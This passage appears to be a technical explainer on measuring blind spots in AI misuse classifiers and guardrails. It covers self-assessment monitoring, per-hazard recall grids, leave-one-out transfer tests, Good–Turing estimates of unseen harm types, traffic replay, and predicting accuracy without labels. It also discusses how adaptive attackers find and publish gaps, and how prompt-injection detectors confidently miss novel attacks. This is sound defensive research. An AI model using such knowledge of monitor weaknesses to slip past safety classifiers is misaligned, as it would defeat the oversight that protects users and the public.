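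On Fable 5, Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment with a stronger classifier, a language model prompted to find potentially harmful conversations. Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that this classifier flagged, and 94% of those it considered high priority, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another model, so a harmful conversation that both models missed would not lower either figure.

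A false-positive rate of 1% would be too high for blocking most traffic, but Anthropic uses self-assessment mainly to decide what people should review. Most flags will probably be false alarms because harmful conversations are so rare, but reviewers can use the priority scores to sort them. 凤凰网 reports that the system also groups flags by organization every night and sends the safety team any account with several serious flags in one day.

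Since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. 凤凰网 reports that in one investigation, Anthropic traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single API customer and sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, Anthropic stopped a group that was using Claude Code to automate online scams in which criminals build a relationship with victims before taking their money. A cyber classifier that excludes ordinary fraud could allow the scam requests and still be working as intended.

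It isn't clear why the other methods missed these cases. Child abuse and fraud are long-established hazards, so the failures don't seem to be due to a harm that nobody had anticipated. Perhaps no suitable classifier was running on that traffic, or perhaps each conversation looked minor until someone saw thousands from the same account. Classifiers that worked better on hazards they weren't trained on might have helped with some of the cases, but checking every conversation for every kind of harm, and then looking for patterns across an account, could have found them without that improvement.

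Self-assessment seems to transfer well between hazards. Anthropic trained it on assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then with reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. 凤凰网 reports that recall on the removed hazard barely fell, and that recall on fraud stayed above 80%.

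This is some of the most encouraging evidence for hazard transfer in a deployed system. The case differs from that of a classifier trained only on chemical weapons because the training data still included many other hazards, and Claude had already learned a great deal about fraud and hacking before it was trained to write assessments. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate also rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. A small classifier given the same training might transfer far less well.

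The method also passes Mythos Preview's mistakes on to Claude. If Mythos Preview doesn't recognize some kind of harm, training on its assessments will teach Claude to ignore that harm, and a test that treats a similar model's verdicts as correct may not reveal the problem.

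## Measuring coverage gaps before deployment

Zhang and colleagues found large-scale misuse by reviewing live conversations, after Claude had received the requests. Developers can find many coverage gaps before deployment. They can first test each listed hazard separately, then retrain the classifier several times, leaving out a different hazard each time, then estimate how many harmful requests fall outside the list, and finally replay realistic traffic.

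A good result on these tests is only as informative as the test set. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) notes that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on tests someone built.

### Step 1: Report recall for every cell of a grid

A classifier that catches 98% of harmful requests on nine hazards and 40% on a tenth has an average recall of 92%, which hides the weak hazard. A developer can avoid this by reporting recall for each combination of hazard, format and language. Ten hazards, four formats (such as short questions, long documents, conversations and agent logs) and five languages make 200 combinations. Each hazard also needs its own hard negatives, because a classifier can get perfect recall on a subject by flagging everything about it.

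Anthropic's account of safety evaluations includes requests where the user wants something harmful and requests where the user means no harm but the answer could still cause it, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. A grid should cover both if the policy does. Anthropic also considers how severe the harm would be, so a developer might reasonably require higher recall on nerve agents than on spam.

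The number of tests in a cell limits what a good result can show. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3/n

which is the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after n tests without a miss. A developer therefore needs about 300 tests to support a claim of "below 1%". Any misses raise the number:

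| Misses observed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Tests needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | about 1,050 |

At 300 tests per cell, the 200-cell grid needs 60,000 harmful prompts. Starting with 30 per cell, or 6,000 in all, makes more sense. Thirty tests without a miss support only the claim that a cell's miss rate is below 10%, but 30 tests are almost certain to expose a cell like the one with 40% recall. The developer can then add prompts to the cells that had misses and to those covering the most dangerous hazards.

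With so many cells, chance alone will produce some misleading results. If the true miss rate were 10% everywhere, about eight of the 200 cells would still show no misses in 30 tests. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.1% would miss at least one of 300 prompts in about a quarter of cells, so a single miss is a reason to test a cell further but doesn't prove a gap.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent, which paraphrases of the same request are not. Suppose 300 prompts consist of 30 ideas, each written in ten ways. The effective number of tests is about

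n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each idea and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 prompts are worth only about 55 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5.5%. Large test sets often have this problem. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024), which describes an early MLCommons benchmark, reports 43,090 test items, all created from templates. The number of distinct ideas behind them is smaller, and it matters more.

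### Choosing the hazards for the grid

Published taxonomies, or lists of harms, are a convenient source of rows. AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark that followed version 0.5, has 12 hazard categories. AIR-Bench 2024 divides harm much more finely, with categories taken from government regulations and company policies. Both were made to test chat models, but a developer can give the same prompts to a classifier.

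| | AILuminate 1.0 | AIR-Bench 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 12 | 314, grouped under four broad headings |
| Prompts | 12,000 hidden, 12,000 for practice | 5,694 |
| Average per category | 1,000 hidden | 18 |
| Upper limit on the miss rate if a category has no misses | 0.3% | about 15% |

AILuminate has enough prompts to measure each category precisely, but some of its categories are very broad. Its "nonviolent crimes" category includes both hacking and fraud, so a classifier that catches nearly all fraud but little hacking could still get a respectable score. AIR-Bench lists security attacks separately and covers subjects that have no category of their own in AILuminate, such as political persuasion and automated decisions about people. But with 18 prompts per category, it can reveal only large gaps.

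A developer can use the AIR-Bench list to find subjects missing from the grid, then write several hundred prompts for each one that the policy covers. Testing all 314 categories at 300 prompts each would take 94,200 prompts, before adding formats or languages. Both benchmarks consist mainly of single text prompts, so the developer also has to supply agent logs and long documents.

Older test collections cover less. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five benchmarks to cover six kinds of risk: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. None is specifically about weapons or cyberattacks. The paper also cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which developers were using to evaluate leading models in March 2024.

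### Prompts that the classifier may have seen

Public test prompts can end up in a classifier's training data, a problem called benchmark contamination. The classifier may then handle those prompts correctly but fail on new prompts about the same hazard. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public benchmark prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. The new prompts also disguised their purpose more, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to contamination.

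A developer can separate these explanations by writing a private prompt to match each public one, with the same hazard, format and degree of disguise. If recall is much lower on the private prompts, contamination is the likely cause. If recall is equally low on both sets, the requests are hard for the classifier.

Private prompts also lose value with use. When a cell does badly, the obvious remedy is to add similar examples to the training data, but the old prompts then measure how well the classifier learned the correction. Each round of changes should be tested on some prompts that weren't used to make those changes. AILuminate's hidden half partly protects against this problem because developers can tune their systems only on the practice half.

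### Step 2: Leave out one hazard at a time

The grid covers hazards that the classifier has trained on. To estimate how it would do on another one, a developer can treat each known hazard as if it were new:

1. Remove every training example about the hazard, harmless ones included, and search the remaining data for examples that overlap with it.
2. Train a new classifier on what is left, with settings chosen without looking at the removed hazard.
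3. Fix the threshold using the remaining hazards and ordinary traffic.
4. Measure recall on the removed hazard, and the false-positive rate on its hard negatives.
5. Put the hazard back and repeat with the next one.

The threshold has to stay fixed because a classifier can rank harmful requests about a new hazard above harmless ones and still flag few of them. A developer who adjusted the threshold using the hazard removed from training would be relying on labels that don't exist for a new hazard.

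It helps to set these results beside those of the ordinary classifier, which trained on everything. The following figures are invented:

| Hazard removed | Recall with full training | Recall after removal | Hard negatives flagged after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 95% | 91% | 4% |
| Cyberattacks | 96% | 58% | 3% |
| Chemical weapons | 97% | 90% | 45% |

The classifier transfers well to fraud but misses a large share of cyberattacks. The last column suggests that it is reacting to the subject of chemistry, which may explain why its chemical-weapons result looks as good as its fraud result.

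Related hazards left in the training data can make transfer look better than it is, as may have happened with LEG. Removing them as a group gives a harder and more useful test. Removing a single dataset is easier but often leaves the hazard in the training data. In *CorrectGuard*, a study of guardrail errors, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) held out one of 13 datasets at a time. Four of the 13 contain indirect prompt injections, so holding out one of those four left the other three in the training data.

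Leaving a hazard out tests transfer only if the remaining data are silent about it, unlike Anthropic's chemical-weapons data, which label ransomware harmless.

The procedure takes at least one training run per hazard, and preferably several, since results can vary between runs. This takes little compute for a probe but a lot for a large fine-tuned model. A developer could run the full procedure on a smaller classifier instead, though larger models may transfer differently between hazards.

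Even a perfect result is weak evidence about hazards nobody listed. If the classifier did well on all ten removed hazards, and those ten were a random sample of all possible hazards, the 95% upper limit on the share of hazards on which it fails would be 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Writing more prompts for the same ten hazards would not lower this figure, because the sample size is the number of hazards.

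The ten hazards are also not a random sample. People list the hazards they know about, and the classifier's underlying language model was probably pretrained on a good deal of text about them. Recall on a hazard that nobody thought to list could easily be lower than in these tests.

### Step 3: Estimate the share of unlisted types

A developer can't name the missing hazards but can estimate how often requests about them will arrive. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) traces it to their work on German ciphers in the Second World War. It needs a sample of harmful requests, sorted into types:

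estimated share of further requests that belong to unseen types = N₁/n

where n is the number of requests in the sample and N₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. If 2,000 harmful requests include 60 types that appear once, about 60/2,000, or 3%, of further harmful requests should be of types that the sample doesn't contain.

The reasoning resembles leaving out one hazard at a time. Removing one request from the sample of 2,000 leaves its type unrepresented only if that request was the sole example. This is true of 60 requests, so a request chosen at random from the sample has a 3% chance of belonging to a type that appears nowhere else in it.

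The estimate is fairly accurate for a sample of this size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, whatever the distribution of types, the average squared error is at most about 0.62/n. For 2,000 requests, that is a typical error of no more than 1.8 percentage points. Guarantees about a single estimate are much looser. A bound that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes from earlier work puts the error, with probability at least 1 − γ, at no more than

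1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n)

With n at 2,000 and γ at 0.05, this comes to 11 points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 14%. Guaranteeing an error within one point would take roughly 257,000 harmful requests, which few developers have.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. Under AILuminate's 12 categories, probably none would appear exactly once in a sample of 2,000 requests, so the estimate would be zero. It could be much higher under a list that distinguishes gift-card scams from fake-invoice scams. Finer distinctions are useful when they separate requests the classifier handles well from those it handles badly. If it handles every kind of payment scam equally well, splitting payment scams into separate types only inflates the estimate.

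The way the developer collected the sample can bias the estimate more seriously. If all 2,000 requests were drawn from those the classifier flagged, the sample can't include a type that the classifier never flags. The sample should come from another source, such as random review or a separate detection method.

*Optimal discovery* gives a version of this estimate for mixed traffic, where only some types are of interest. N₁ counts the types of interest that appear once, while n counts all requests. If the 2,000 harmful requests came from a complete review of 20 million, then 60/20,000,000, or about 3 requests per million, should be harmful and of an unseen type.

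Combining the estimate with the results of leaving hazards out shows how much unlisted types contribute to the overall miss rate. Suppose unlisted types make up 3% of harmful requests, and recall is 95% on listed types and 60% on removed ones. Misses on listed types then make up 0.97 × 0.05, or 4.9%, of harmful requests, and misses on unlisted types make up 0.03 × 0.40, or 1.2%. On these figures, the developer would prevent more misses by improving recall on known hazards. That conclusion could change if the unlisted types include something catastrophic.

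### Attackers who look for gaps

The Good–Turing formula assumes that future requests are drawn independently from the same distribution as the sample, a condition that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) also states. Ordinary misuse may roughly meet this condition for a few weeks. Requests from attackers who adapt to the classifier do not, because they depend on what it blocked before.

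In the example above, unlisted types make up 3% of harmful requests, and the classifier catches 60% of them. Someone whose request of a listed type is blocked can switch to an unlisted type. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of getting through, they will need 2.5 attempts on average. If they publish the method, many others may copy it, and the unlisted type could soon make up most of the harmful traffic. Overall recall would then fall from about 94% towards 60%, or lower if the classifier always misses the published method.

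Copying also makes the estimate misleading. A thousand copies of one successful request add a thousand to n and nothing to N₁, so the estimated share of unseen types falls while the damage from a newly discovered gap rises.

For this reason, developers also need people or programs that deliberately search for gaps. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated red-teaming system that Anthropic compared with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks. The bounties targeted its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic wanted the system to find at least as much as all the bounty participants combined, and in October it marked the goal as completed.

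Red-teaming measures how much effort it takes to find a gap, which may be small even when sampling shows that users rarely run into it. A determined attacker may need only an afternoon to find a gap that affects one request in a million. But Anthropic's red-teaming searched for new ways past classifiers for a known hazard. To find an unlisted hazard, red-teamers need a broader task, such as getting help with anything that would seriously hurt people.

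### Step 4: Replay realistic traffic

The earlier steps use test sets in which harmful requests are far more common than in real traffic. If a hazard accounts for 100 cases in a million requests, a classifier with a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.5% catches 60 cases and misses 40. It also raises about 5,000 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 84 is correct.

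The developer can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. The top and bottom rows here are invented for comparison:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Misses | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05% | 70 | 500 | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.5% | 40 | 5,000 | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 10 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Whether 5,000 false alarms per million requests is acceptable depends on what the system does with a flagged request. If it blocks the answer, 5,000 harmless requests are refused. If it sends the conversation to a larger model, the false alarms use a little more computation. If it sends the conversation to a person who needs two minutes to read it, reviewing the false alarms takes about 167 hours.

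To measure these rates, a developer can take a recent sample of traffic, with its real mixture of lengths, languages and attached files, and insert harmful test requests whose labels are known. The developer then measures recall on the inserted requests and the false-positive rate on the rest. The inserted requests should resemble the surrounding traffic, so if half of real requests include long files, half of the inserted ones should too.

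The false-positive rate is easy to estimate from unlabelled traffic. If 100 in a million requests are harmful, the classifier in the middle row flags 0.506% of all requests, and its true false-positive rate is 0.500%, so treating every flag as false gives nearly the right answer. About 76,000 requests are enough to estimate a rate of 0.5% to within a tenth of its value.

Estimating recall takes more review. The 40 missed cases are among nearly 995,000 unflagged requests, so a reviewer reading them at random would find about one missed case in every 25,000 requests. Inserting known cases avoids that search, but it measures recall only for hazards and types of disguise that the developer already knows.

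The replay should send requests through every route that real requests take, including internal platforms like those where Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run.

Privacy rules can prevent some of this work. Faulkner and colleagues note that major AI platforms offer customers terms under which the provider keeps no data or lets no employee read it. A developer can then use volunteers' conversations or a public collection such as WildChat instead, but neither is likely to match the traffic of a bank or a hospital, the sort of customers who might ask for such terms.

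### Predicting accuracy without labels

Hundreds of labelled requests per cell are hard to produce, especially when only a few experts can write them. Researchers have therefore tried to predict a classifier's accuracy on new data from unlabelled examples alone.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence. It starts with labelled examples from the familiar data and finds a confidence level t such that

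share of familiar examples with confidence below t = error rate on familiar examples

The predicted error on new data is the share of new examples with confidence below the same threshold t. For example, suppose a classifier is wrong on 4% of familiar requests and its confidence is below 0.8 on 4% of them, so t is 0.8. If its confidence is below 0.8 on 15% of the new requests, the predicted error is 15%.

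The predictions were off by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points on most of the shifts that Garg and colleagues tested, such as blurred photographs or a new collection of the same kinds of image, and by about 7 points on a set of online comments labelled toxic or harmless. The closest parallel to a new hazard is a group of image tests that kept the same categories but used new kinds of object within each. The average error on these tests was between about 7 and 20 points, even after the researchers had used familiar data to adjust the classifiers' confidence scores, and rival methods did worse.

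*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) found that a simpler method, which compares the classifier's average confidence on the old and new data, performed very well in the paper's tests. But the same method had been off by 21 to 29 points in the image tests with new kinds of object, so good results on one type of shift are weak evidence of how well it will work on another.

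Garg and colleagues proved that no method can predict accuracy under every shift. Assumptions about the shift determine accuracy on the new data only if they also determine the correct labels, so predicting accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best classifier. The two-feature example from domain-shift theory shows how a prediction can fail. A classifier that has learned "topic and intent" may be confident that every cyber request is harmless. Thresholded confidence then predicts almost perfect accuracy, although recall is zero.

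Real detectors make such confident mistakes. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three detectors of prompt injection on kinds of attack that differed from those in a standard benchmark. When they missed an attack, they nearly always scored it as almost certainly safe. The usual calibration error can hide this because it is averaged over attacks and harmless inputs together. One detector had a calibration error of 0.06 on all inputs but 0.91 on the attacks alone. Biswas shows that m confident misses among N inputs add at most m/N to the average, so the 40 misses in a million requests above would add at most 0.00004.

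Accurate guardrails can also have unreliable confidence scores. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts and a calibration error of 34.9%. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guardrails tested but had less reliable confidence scores. Qwen3Guard also had a high rate of errors made with more than 90% confidence.

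Training with a confidence penalty can help a classifier decide more cases in unfamiliar formats. Pham and colleagues let UniGuard decide a case only when its confidence exceeded a threshold chosen on development data, where it had to decide at least 80% of cases. Without the penalty, the model decided a much smaller share of cases in unfamiliar formats, but its F1 on those cases was still high because it accepted only easy ones. A developer who measures accuracy only on accepted cases should therefore also report how many cases the classifier left undecided.

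Agreement between models is another possible source of information. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared how often pairs of neural networks gave the same verdict on familiar and on new images. For many shifts, the two rates of agreement lay close to a straight line after a transformation, and accuracy lay on almost the same line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

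where Φ⁻¹ reverses the normal probability function Φ. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so a developer can find a and b from agreement and then use them to predict accuracy. If a were 0.8 and b were −0.3, a classifier with 95% accuracy on familiar data would have a predicted accuracy of about 85% on the new data.

Where the pattern held, the predictions were within about 2 points of the true accuracy. The pattern failed on two of the eight main datasets, one of tissue images from cancer patients and one of wildlife camera photographs. The method gives some warning of this, because agreement stops following a line when accuracy does. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models.

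The method can fail if the safety classifiers share a blind spot. A developer who trains twenty classifiers on the same synthetic chemistry conversations may get twenty that have all learned the same "topic and intent" rule. They would agree on almost every cyber request and all miss the harmful ones. Classifiers with different training data and underlying models are less likely to make the same mistakes, though they may still have learned from similar text.

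Faulkner and colleagues took a more direct approach and asked a second model whether each guardrail verdict was correct. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the input, the verdict and ten labelled examples from other datasets. The figures are averages over the held-out datasets, which include jailbreaks and prompt injections as well as plainly harmful requests. For each guardrail, the last column gives the best of three ways of prompting GPT-5.4:

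| Guardrail | Harmful inputs missed | Verdicts that were correct | Verdicts that GPT-5.4 judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 2 billion parameters | 59% | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 46% | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 49% | 69% | 83% |

The middle column is also the score for assuming that the guardrail is always right, so GPT-5.4 added a lot of information. It identified 61% to 72% of the guardrails' errors, but results varied widely between datasets. For Qwen3Guard, GPT-5.4 beat that assumption on only six of the 13 datasets.

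To judge whether a guardrail's verdict is correct, GPT-5.4 has to classify the input itself, so much of the benefit may come from its being a better classifier than the guardrails. A developer who can afford to run it on all traffic could use its verdicts directly. Running it on a sample of traffic can show where a cheaper classifier tends to fail, but any hazard that GPT-5.4 also fails to recognize will look safe. When Faulkner and colleagues replaced the text with a privacy-protecting numerical fingerprint and used a small neural network as the judge, the improvement shrank to at most 3 points, and for Qwen3Guard it disappeared.

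Most of these methods are also limited because they predict accuracy over all requests, so even a perfect prediction can hide a complete failure on the rare harmful ones. To apply them to harmful requests alone, a developer would need to know which requests are harmful, and could then measure recall directly. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a related problem. When the shift could be of any kind, a labelled sample from the new data can guarantee performance on each class, but unlabelled data can only show how the inputs have changed.

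Even a small sample can expose a serious gap. If experts write 50 varied requests about a new hazard and the classifier catches 20, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 28% to 54%. That interval is too wide to rank two similar classifiers, but it shows that this one can't be relied on for that hazard.
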